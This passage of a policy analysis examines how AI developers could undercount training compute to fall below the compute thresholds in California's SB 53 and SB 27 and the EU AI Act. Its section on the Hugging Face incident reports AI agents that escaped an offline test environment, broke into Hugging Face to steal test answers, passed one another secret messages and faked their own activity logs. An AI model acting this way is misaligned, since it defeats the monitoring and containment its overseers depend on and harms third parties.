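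They propose converting inference compute above the baseline into an equivalent amount of training compute. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10^15 FLOP on inference instead of 10^11. They count the excess as a hundredfold increase in training compute, which brings the model to 10^26 FLOP and over the European threshold. They describe the increase in inference compute as three factors of ten, but it is four, which is past the point where their own general rate levels off.

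The baseline is a bigger problem than the arithmetic error. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference compute as the amount used per request, but their baseline of 10^11 FLOP is enough for only one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes more than 10^14 FLOP. Taken literally, their rule would count almost every chatbot as using a thousand times the normal amount and would multiply its training total by 100. A workable rule would first have to define a normal answer.

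Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that developers would find this route profitable. A rough calculation supports them for popular products. A developer that trains with 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 saves 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If each 1,000-token answer then takes 1,000 times the usual computation for a model of that size, it uses about 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, compared with 1.8 × 10^15 for an ordinary answer from the larger model. The extra computation cancels out the saving after about 560 million answers, or about 6 billion if each answer takes only 100 times the usual computation. A widely used chatbot could reach either number quickly, but a company that keeps a model for its own research might never do so. The loophole therefore matters most for models used internally, which are the hardest for outsiders to observe.

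Enforcement would be difficult too. If inference can replace 99.99 per cent of the training compute for coding, a regulator with a threshold of 10^25 would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^21. Pistillo and Villalobos counted hundreds of models above 10^23 alone. The amount of inference can also change after release, since a developer can let a model reason for longer without altering its parameters. A simpler approach would be to leave the training total unchanged and require developers to test covered models at the highest inference budget they sell or use themselves. That would measure the extra ability directly, but it would miss models below the threshold.

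### A low total without a method

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish did not explain how Anthropic counted.

If the totals follow SB 53's definition, most of a leading developer's releases in 2026 did not count as "frontier models" in California. Lawmakers excluded foundation models below the compute threshold as one of several changes to address opposition to the bill, according to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature also dropped independent audits and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

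But "less than 10^26" could describe very different amounts of compute. If the invented ledger were scaled up tenfold, a developer that used 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP could report 0.8 × 10^26, and that figure would also exclude the compute used for any teacher model.

Companies that release several versions of a model a year have another choice to make. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training and then releases three versions, with 1, 1.5 and 1.9 × 10^25 of further training. In units of 10^25 FLOP, where the American threshold is 10, the totals could be:

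| Version | Its own further training | Pre-training plus its own further training | Pre-training plus all further training so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Second | 1.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Third | 1.9 | 9.9 | 12.4 |

SB 53 rules out the smallest totals, because it requires a developer to include the original training run. The middle column is right if each version started again from the pre-trained model, and the last column if each version continued from the one before. "Most of our models used less than 10^26" would be true only in the first case.

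The word "most" can also mislead, because a company that releases four small models and one enormous one can truthfully say that most of its models are under the threshold. This may partly explain why McCandlish's statement seems so different from the figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Both could be correct. Anthropic might also train more efficiently than its rivals, or count less of its compute. Without a list of the activities and earlier models included in each total, nobody outside the company can tell drift from narrow counting.

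Anthropic wants a lower threshold, and the smaller its totals are, the stronger its case. It therefore has a motive to quote low numbers even though it doesn't seem to be using the figure to escape regulation. This is another reason to ask how it calculated the figure.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could perform cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and confined them to an environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

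Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that this one "did not meet the threshold". He could have meant the compute threshold or the severity at which an incident becomes reportable. The office's statement to Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company suggests he meant severity, since it concerns the type of incident, not the size of the model.

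The definition of a critical safety incident is certainly narrow enough to explain the result. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its four categories. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth requires no harm, but the incident has to pass three tests:

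- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
- The incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the second test was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an escape. They considered the third test the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. On deception, they wrote in July that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

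Better evidence of deception came in late August, more than two weeks after Snow gave his answer. The research group METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The deception test now looks much easier to meet, but the incident still has to pass the third test. *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in December the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan still said it was unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had been reportable.

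The compute threshold could also have ruled out a duty to report. The fourth category applies only to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer would not have to report deception by a model trained with 9 × 10^25. No official has given a training total for either of OpenAI's models, but both were probably large enough. The Carnegie Endowment reported in October 2025 that outside analysts placed recent OpenAI models over 10^26. So the official statements support only one explanation, the definition of a reportable incident.

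State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. Whether it would have also depends on an unpublished compute count, because SB 1047 had the same compute threshold in addition to its cost test.

California gets some information about models that companies use internally. The California Legislature's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face incident, though EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

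OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. The change would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but only if the developer's compute count put the model over the threshold.

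### The state review and the case for 10^25

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he cited AI agents that had worked "at times independently and at times collectively, to defeat security protocols". The Government Operations Agency wrote the review with advice from four outside experts and the emergency services office, and published it on November 18.

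The summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes these main recommendations:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and independent bodies would test models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and develop verified ways to shut down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
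- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

If lawmakers apply the baseline standards to literally "all AI companies", developers could not escape them by lowering their compute totals. The other recommendations would still need a rule for deciding which models are powerful enough to be covered. According to Transformer's *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

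In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would change both parts of SB 53 at issue in the Hugging Face case. It would lower the bar for a catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, as Wolffe reports, and require companies to disclose incidents in which they lost control of a model. The blogger thezvi, in *RTFB*, reads the bill as also cutting the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP. A separate bill, SB 27, uses the same figure, so Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that its limits would not apply to a developer that has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP.

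Anthropic supports a threshold of 10^25. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation because of the risks of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of human control. McCandlish's statement supports the specific number, because a law meant for the most advanced models would not achieve much if it missed most of the models that one of the leading companies released in a year.

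David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on November 30 that a threshold of 10^25 would burden smaller firms. According to EconoTimes, he argued that leading models use about 100 times as much compute, so the rules would reach developers of much weaker systems. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, he said, which would give them an advantage over smaller competitors.

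Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP is no longer a large amount. At 40 per cent utilisation and $2 a chip-hour, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The Future Society estimates that complying with the European rules costs roughly €1 million, which would add about 8 per cent. That share will rise as computing gets cheaper, unless compliance gets cheaper too.

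His argument is weaker against a law that also has a revenue threshold. SB 53 currently applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the legislature kept that revenue threshold, lowering the compute threshold would mostly extend the heavier duties to more models from large companies. thezvi similarly argues that the meaningful restrictions in the two new bills fall only on the leading labs.

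The dispute is partly about what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models should rise as training runs grow, and 10^25 is already too low for that. One meant to find every model that could help someone attack a power grid should fall as training becomes more efficient. The second purpose fits the concerns behind the California bills better, and a revenue threshold can spare small firms much of the burden.

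A lower threshold would also be harder for the largest developers to game. A company that actually used 1.1 × 10^26 would have to leave out more than nine-tenths of its compute to get below 10^25, whereas leaving out a tenth is enough now. The temptation to undercount would shift to developers with totals just over 10^25, whose models are generally less capable.

### Measuring capability instead

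Lawmakers could avoid much of this trouble by regulating models according to what they can do. In 2024, California considered combining a capability test with a compute threshold. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, a May draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That would have dealt with drift, because the bill would still have covered a more efficient model that reached the same performance with less compute. But leading models soon get nearly every question right on a popular benchmark, and the legislature removed the test from the final bill.

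In November 2026, OpenAI suggested a different measure, perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick for these limits.

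To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln(probability of each correct token))

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Scaling laws link training compute to this kind of prediction error, so a compute total helps to forecast what perplexity measures directly. Better data, a stronger teacher or hundreds of experiments will all lower a model's perplexity if they improve its predictions, even when the developer's accounts leave them out.

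Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

Both criticisms are convincing. Perplexity depends on how confident a model's predictions are as well as how accurate they are. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. If its developer makes it less confident, so that the probability drops to 0.5, its perplexity rises to 2. The correct token is still the most likely one, so the model can write exactly the same text despite a much worse score.

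Even when companies report perplexity honestly, their figures can be hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability, 2^−500, to a passage. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their perplexities are 4 and about 5.7, even though they predicted the passage equally well. Testers can fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they also have to keep the test text secret so that nobody trains on it.

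Perplexity misses some capability gains, and this problem is harder to fix. The standard test gives a model no time to reason before it predicts the next token, so it doesn't measure what the model gains from extra inference compute. It also captures little of the gain from reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit based on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A developer close to the limit could stop pre-training, use its remaining chips for reinforcement learning, and keep making the model more capable with little change in perplexity.

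## Who counts as the developer when work is split

The counts so far apply when one company trains a model, adds up the compute and reports the total. Development may also be split, with one company training a base model, a second extending it, and a third finishing and selling it. If a law counts each company's compute separately, all three can stay below a threshold that the finished model exceeds.

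Here is an invented example, in units of 10^24 FLOP. The European threshold is 10 in these units.

| Company | Work | Its own compute | Compute in the model so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pre-training | 7 | 7 |
| B | Further training on computer code | 2 | 9 |
| C | Reinforcement learning, then sale | 2 | 11 |

No company has a total above 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model that customers buy took 11 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A single company doing the same work would have had to notify the European Commission.

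Counting by model instead of by company does not solve this on its own. If each handover creates a new model whose count starts at zero, the totals are still 7, 2 and 2. A rule has to include the earlier compute in the count when the parameters pass to another company, and make one of the companies responsible for the combined total.

Companies may split work because few can afford to pre-train a large model, but they may also have legal reasons. Yew and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act assigns different duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and that providers usually have the heaviest. A firm can therefore reduce its duties by arranging to take a different role.

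### Partners, purchases and affiliates

Casper and colleagues define a developer as the entity that creates a model, and add that one developer "can encompass multiple legal entities in formal partnership". If A, B and C have agreed to build the model together, they are one developer with a total of 11. Casper and colleagues also tell developers to count the compute used to produce the things they buy. If C instead bought B's model, and B had bought A's, C would still have to count all 11.

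This leaves a gap for informal cooperation. Suppose companies A and B have the same investor, who persuades A to give B its model's parameters for free. The companies have no formal partnership, B has bought nothing, and the model isn't public. A regulator could close the gap by making companies count the compute behind any private model they start from, however they got it. Casper and colleagues also leave crowdsourced training, in which many people contribute computing power to one model, to more detailed standards.

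California's SB 53 groups companies by ownership. The full text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines an affiliate as a person (which in law includes a company) that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Control can be indirect, so companies connected through a chain of holding companies still count as affiliates.

However, the law adds affiliates together only for the revenue test. The compute test applies to a "frontier developer", the person that trains or intends to train a model above 10^26 operations. Suppose every number in the example were ten times as large, and one parent company owned A, B and C. Their combined revenue might far exceed $500 million, but that matters only if one of them is a frontier developer. On the most natural reading, none of them is, because the largest has used only 7 × 10^25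 operations.

The state could argue that C must add A's 7 × 10^25 to its own 2 × 10^25, because SB 53 includes the original training run in a model's total. That makes 9 × 10^25, which is still below the threshold. The total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 only if C must also count B's compute, but the law mentions only the changes that "the developer applies". The state might instead argue that the parent company started the training and always intended to use the full amount. Lawmakers could avoid the argument by adding affiliates' compute together, as they already do with revenue.

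Even then, the rule would depend on what counts as control, which SB 53 does not define. A cloud company might own 40 per cent of a laboratory, supply all its chips and have first claim on its models without clearly controlling it. Companies have long set up entities to fall just outside such tests, for example to keep debts off their balance sheets.

### The European one-third rule

The European Commission treats anything a provider does to its model after pre-training starts, or that someone else does on the provider's behalf, as part of the same model and counts it toward the same total. If C hired A and B to build the model and then sold it under its own name, C would be the provider, with a total of 11. If a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

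The Commission has a separate rule for a downstream modifier, a company that changes somebody else's model on its own account. The modifier becomes the provider of the changed model if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold for a significant change is more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Because the same model is being trained in both cases, this is roughly a test of how much data the modifier used:

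modification ÷ original ≈ (6 × parameters × new tokens) ÷ (6 × parameters × original tokens) = new tokens ÷ original tokens

The Commission chose a relative test because a fixed number of FLOP would be harder on people who modify large models, since training a large model on the same text takes more compute. But someone modifying Llama 3 405B could train it on another 5 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and not meet the test. That is more than the European threshold but less than a third of the model's original compute. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed that a few per cent of the original compute can be enough to change a model's abilities considerably. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today, and describes it as forward-looking.

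In the example, a third of A's compute is about 2.3. B and C each used 2, so neither becomes a provider if they worked independently. Training the finished model took 11 in total, but A is responsible only for the 7 it used.

The Commission does not settle whether repeated small modifications add up, which matters even for a single modifier. If B trained A's model four times, using 0.7 each time, each round would be a tenth of the original, but the total would be 2.8, which is over a third. Counting each round separately would let any modifier avoid the test by splitting the work into small enough rounds. Adding the rounds together fits the Commission's purpose better, because it wants to know how much the model has changed, regardless of the number of steps.

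With several modifiers, each one's share also depends on which model counts as the "original". If C measures against the version it got from B, its share is 2 ÷ 9, or 22 per cent. Measured against A's model, C's share is 29 per cent, and B's and C's changes together come to 57 per cent. The Commission could require modifiers to measure from the last version that had a provider, and to add up the compute used for all modifications since then. C would then become the provider. It would have to count the compute behind the parameters it started from, which brings the total to 11, and notify the Commission.

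C would need figures from A and B to do this. The present rules already give modifiers some reason to ask for them. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original total, the Commission replaces it with a default. For a model without systemic risk, the modifier then becomes a provider if it used more than a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22. B used 60 times that amount, so it would become a provider if A kept its total secret, but not if A disclosed it to B. Orrick expects original providers to add licence terms on modifications, such as a requirement to share performance information. These terms could also require modifiers to pass on compute totals.

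Under the draft guidelines, a company's changes to its own model could create a new model, but Orrick notes that the final version applies the one-third rule only to other companies. The original provider therefore has to keep adding its own later training to the total, even if each round is small. Having an independent company do the same training can avoid this, so it matters a great deal whether that company is acting "on behalf of" the provider. In doubtful cases, the Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's parameters. If B fine-tunes A's model through an online service and A keeps the parameters, A may still count as the one modifying it.

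The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could argue that B or C had changed the model significantly even with less compute than that. It can also classify a capable model as having systemic risk regardless of its total training compute. Both options depend on officials noticing the model, and no company in the example has to report its compute to them.

A separate rule lets the first company pass on its duties. If A clearly forbids the use of its model in Europe and B builds it into a product there anyway, the Commission treats B as the model's provider. Someone in Europe then has the duties, but B may know very little about how A trained the model.

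### Models that anyone can download

Suppose A publishes its parameters for free, and B and C download them without speaking to A. Casper and colleagues would leave A's 7 out of B's and C's totals, as would the Frontier Model Forum. B would count 2. C would count 4 if it bought B's version, or 2 if B had also published its work.

The reasons for the exemption are the same as for open teacher models. The records are often poor, and anyone can use the model anyway. Without an exemption, a start-up that took an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and trained it further to draft leases would be responsible for a model at three times the European threshold.

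Without the six-month exception that Casper and colleagues proposed for a developer's own releases, a developer could publish a half-finished model, then continue to train it with the count back at zero. Their definition of a developer includes formal partners, so having a partner finish the training wouldn't avoid the exception.

Six months is a long wait. At the fourfold yearly improvement in efficiency that SemiAnalysis cited, developers need half as much compute to reach the same ability after six months, so A could then replace its 7 units of pre-training with about 3.5 units of new training. Waiting would still take 7 units off A's count, but rivals would have had the base model for half a year.

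A project's start date is easier to manipulate than a model's release date. A developer could spend those six months preparing data and running experiments, then officially open the project on the first day of the seventh month. A regulator could instead date the project from the first recorded use of chips or staff time on it. The exception also doesn't cover a friendly company with no formal agreement, which could download A's model and start work the same day.

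The European Commission is stricter with providers, because its exemption for public material covers synthetic data but not the model parameters they start from. Modifiers avoid this rule only because the one-third test keeps them from becoming providers.

California's vetoed SB 1047 set a lower threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. That would not help in the tenfold version of the example, because A's model was below the main threshold when B received it. A better rule would cover a company if its finished model is over the threshold and the company itself added more than some minimum, such as 10^24 FLOP in Europe. C would be covered because it added 2 units and finished with 11, but B would not, because its version stopped at 9. A hobbyist who spent $50 adjusting an open model would not be covered. This rule would work whether the earlier companies were partners, sellers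 or strangers.

It would mainly burden companies that build on large open models. Adding 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.4 million at $2 a chip-hour, roughly what The Future Society estimates it costs to comply with the European rules. Lawmakers could reduce that burden by limiting a modifier's duties to the changes it made, as the AI Act already does for documentation.

### Counting the whole company

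Casper and colleagues note that lawmakers may prefer to regulate developers or families of models, because closely related models are hard to separate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for regulating developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They think a law should apply to a company because of the company's characteristics, and then cover all its risky activities. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

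Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the difficulty of counting compute. States might differ on which activities to include, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another. Regulators would also have to spend their limited time auditing training runs, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no matching gain in safety.

One of their examples is especially hard for any rule about models. Suppose a covered model discovers a much better design, and the developer uses it to train a new model that stays under the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether to count some of the first model's compute toward the second, and whether the answer changes if human researchers helped. A company-based rule avoids the question because the same company built both models.

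Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies. It might also own a very capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a weaker one that does, and the two could be dangerous together. They compare frontier AI to banking, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines are approved one at a time, but a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it is made.

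A company-wide R&D total also helps prevent narrow counting. It includes experiments, discarded branches, teacher models and abandoned projects, so a company can't lower it by moving work from one of these categories to another, and nobody has to divide shared research among several models. A spending test also covers well-funded young companies that a revenue test would miss.

It misses companies that spend little. At $2 a chip-hour, a developer could complete seven runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year for just under $1 billion in computing. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax would have fallen far short of that amount on their disclosed R&D compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan see sparing smaller companies as an advantage, and doing so does focus regulators on the five to ten American firms that they say build frontier systems. But the approach depends on the most worrying models continuing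 to come from the biggest spenders.

Companies can also divide or relabel their spending:

- **Separate entities.** Three sister companies could spend $400 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention regulating "closely related groups of entities" in some cases, but their sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity". Adding an affiliate clause would fix this for companies under common control.
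- **Labels.** A company could classify some model training as product engineering or customer support. A detailed list of what counts as R&D would help, though it would bring back some of the arguments about which activities to count.
- **Timing of costs.** A company that buys $2 billion of chips might spread the cost over five years and report $400 million a year. The law would need to specify which figure to use.

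Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers above both its revenue and compute thresholds, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. If exceeding either threshold were enough to trigger the requirements, a company would have to stay below both, but the law would also cover more small developers and more large companies with modest models.

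California still has to decide which companies its "trust but verify" approach should cover. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists this among the early design choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. The state's technology department must make its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power to address opposition, according to the California State Assembly.

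### SB 27 and its billion-dollar test

On December 7, 2026, State Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The bill is meant to slow the development of more powerful AI. It combines a company-based test with a compute threshold, and developers could get around either one by dividing the work.

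Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, have published a detailed analysis of the bill. They support it and advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms are mostly arguments for making it stronger. They say it applies to a "very large frontier developer", defined as one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending total includes both computing and staff pay. Using the past 12 months rather than a calendar year makes it harder for a developer to avoid the test by moving a large expense from December to January.

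From April 2027, such a developer would face two main limits. It could use only a certain share of its computing power for frontier R&D. After each change to a frontier model's parameters, it would also have to wait before using that model in its own AI research. During the wait it could still train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security work. The bill does not yet specify the share or the length of the wait.

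Lifland and colleagues' biggest concern about its scope is that both limits cover only models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company could avoid them by doing its research with smaller models. They think a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the older, larger models that a company would be allowed to use after waiting several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

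How soon this would happen depends on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency quadruples each year, a new model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would match a six-month-old model trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would take about 20 months of progress at that rate. The loophole would therefore be modest at first unless efficiency improves much faster than that. However, a developer could save some of that time by training the small model on answers from a larger one whose waiting period had ended.

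The same threshold weakens the billion-dollar test. Lifland and colleagues read the bill as counting only R&D on models above 10^25 FLOP, and worry that companies will easily stay below $1 billion. A company that spent $900 million on large models and $700 million on small ones would fall outside the bill, despite spending $1.6 billion in total. Much of the work on a large model consists of experiments on small ones, so a company might stay below the limit without changing its behaviour. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent only about $480 million of its 2024 R&D compute budget on final training runs. If the law counted little beyond final runs, even a company of that size could have argued that it was below the limit. Lawmakers could prevent this by counting all general-purpose AI research, whatever the size of the model.

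Outsourcing is another concern because a start-up could do AI research using a large developer's newest model, with no waiting period and without adding to that developer's R&D share. The results might then reach the developer.

Developers have more reason to do this because selling access to a model counts as serving customers. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and the law caps R&D at 40. It uses 40 for its own research, 50 for customers and 10 for safety. One customer, a start-up, uses 15 of those 50 units to test new training methods, then sells what it learns to the developer. The developer reports an R&D share of 40 per cent, but 55 per cent of its computing power goes into research that it can use.

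Counting affiliates together would stop this only if the developer controlled the start-up. The European test would also cover research the developer had ordered, because that work would be done on its behalf. Casper and colleagues' rule on purchases would extend to results the developer bought later. None of these rules would cover a start-up that published its findings openly, but that might be acceptable because the developer's rivals would learn just as much.

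The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its computing power. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies will choose the method and assign work to chips to get the lowest R&D share. A company with many kinds of chip has more ways to do this, since the result depends on how it converts work on one kind into equivalent work on another.

Developers would have to publish monthly reports showing how they divide computing power among reducing risks, R&D and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland and colleagues found that independent verification would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the R&D cap, and that the regulator would have no power to audit the figures before then. During those 18 months, a company could therefore report its spending using its own method.

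Supporters have so far mostly defended the bill as urgent. thezvi endorsed it but conceded that a year ago the risk of poor implementation would have been too great. In reactions collected in the same post, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said the perfect should not be the enemy of the good, while Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, liked other provisions but worried about limiting R&D to a share of computing power. These arguments for passing an imperfect bill don't answer the concerns about outsourcing or measurement.

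Lawmakers can still change the definitions, because the session doesn't begin in earnest until January 4, 2027. Congress could also override state laws on AI model development. A draft of the Great American AI Act would do so for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), though nobody has formally introduced the bill.

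## Exemptions for safety work, estimates and the choice of units

Even when a law settles which activities, models and companies count toward a total, a developer can reduce the total it reports by labeling some training as safety work and leaving it out, using the lowest estimate the rules allow, or choosing a convenient unit. Each of these usually changes the total by less than a factor of two, but the effects can add up.

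### Exempting safety work

Suppose a developer has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP on a model, just under the European threshold, and wants to use another 2 × 10^23 to make it safer. If that training counts, it pushes the model over the threshold and the developer takes on new duties. To avoid this, Casper and colleagues would let developers leave work they do only to reduce risk out of the count.

Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. For example, a developer can say it is training a model to follow instructions more reliably to keep it under control, but this training also makes the model more useful. Casper and colleagues therefore allow exemptions only if the developer justifies each one in a form that an auditor can check. A good justification would record what the work was, how much compute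 it took and where the results went.

A developer that runs a small model over its training pictures to find and delete sexual images of children would easily qualify for a safety exemption. The filtering doesn't make the final model better at anything its customers want, and an auditor can confirm that the filter produced only a list of files to delete. A filter with 300 million parameters that divides each picture into 256 pieces needs only about 8 × 10^20 FLOP to check five billion pictures, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the European threshold. The exemption would no longer be justified if the developer also used the filter to pick out the best pictures.

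It is less clear whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests should be exempt. Learning to decline questions about nerve gas gives a model no new skill. But developers usually mix in harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so that the model doesn't refuse too much, and these examples make it more useful. An auditor could compare test scores before and after the training to see whether other abilities improved. The European Commission doesn't exempt this work, because it changes the model's parameters.

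Counting refusal training would rarely discourage it, though. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The developer at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could do that more than 1,600 times before crossing the threshold.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback should not qualify for a safety exemption. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People may prefer harmless answers, but they also prefer clear and correct ones. Erben and colleagues note that this technique can substantially improve particular capabilities with relatively little compute. Each parameter update reflects all of these preferences at once, so the developer cannot measure the safety compute separately and subtract it.

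In these cases, the work that most deserves an exemption is too small to affect the count much, and the work that might be large enough to matter also improves the model. Safety training could become more expensive, but for now a narrow exemption does little harm, while a broad one mostly encourages developers to relabel other work as safety work.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest a stricter test for a related problem, which is how to limit the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They admit they can't define this crisply, so companies would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they had classed as not improving capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, weighted by compute, so an auditor would be most likely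 to see the large ones. A mislabelled project that accounted for 10 per cent of the compute in that class would have about a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws. At 2 per cent, the chance would be about 45 per cent.

### What a 30 per cent margin allows

The 30 per cent margin that the European Commission allows is a share of the reported estimate, so the true total can be up to 30 per cent higher than the reported one:

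true total ≤ 1.3 × reported total

A developer with a true total of 1.3 × 10^25 can therefore report 1.0 × 10^25, which is at the threshold but not over it. If the margin were 30 per cent of the true total instead, a developer with a true total of 1.42 × 10^25 could report a figure below the threshold.

The Commission allows a margin because developers may have to estimate the total before they finish training, not to let them under-report. It expects them to use their best judgement and to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. A developer whose own records indicate 1.3 × 10^25 would struggle to explain why it reported 1.0 × 10^25. The legal threshold also applies to the compute a developer actually used, and the guidelines cannot raise it because they are not binding. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer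 with a plausible, well-documented low estimate would therefore have a good defence.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a developer that notifies the Commission must include its estimate and its method, with any approximations. Those details would be most useful for models reported just below the threshold, whose developers don't have to notify anyone. The Commission could ask for them whenever the estimate plus 30 per cent is above the 10^25 threshold, that is, for any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24. Some of those models would really be below the threshold, and their developers could show this with a more precise measurement.

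### Using two estimates

Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for AI models. In each pair, one estimate was based on hardware and the other on parameters. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was sometimes much larger.

They propose that developers calculate both and report the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two multiplied together. If the estimates are 1.0 and 1.4 × 10^25, the result is:

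√(1.0 × 1.4) ≈ 1.18

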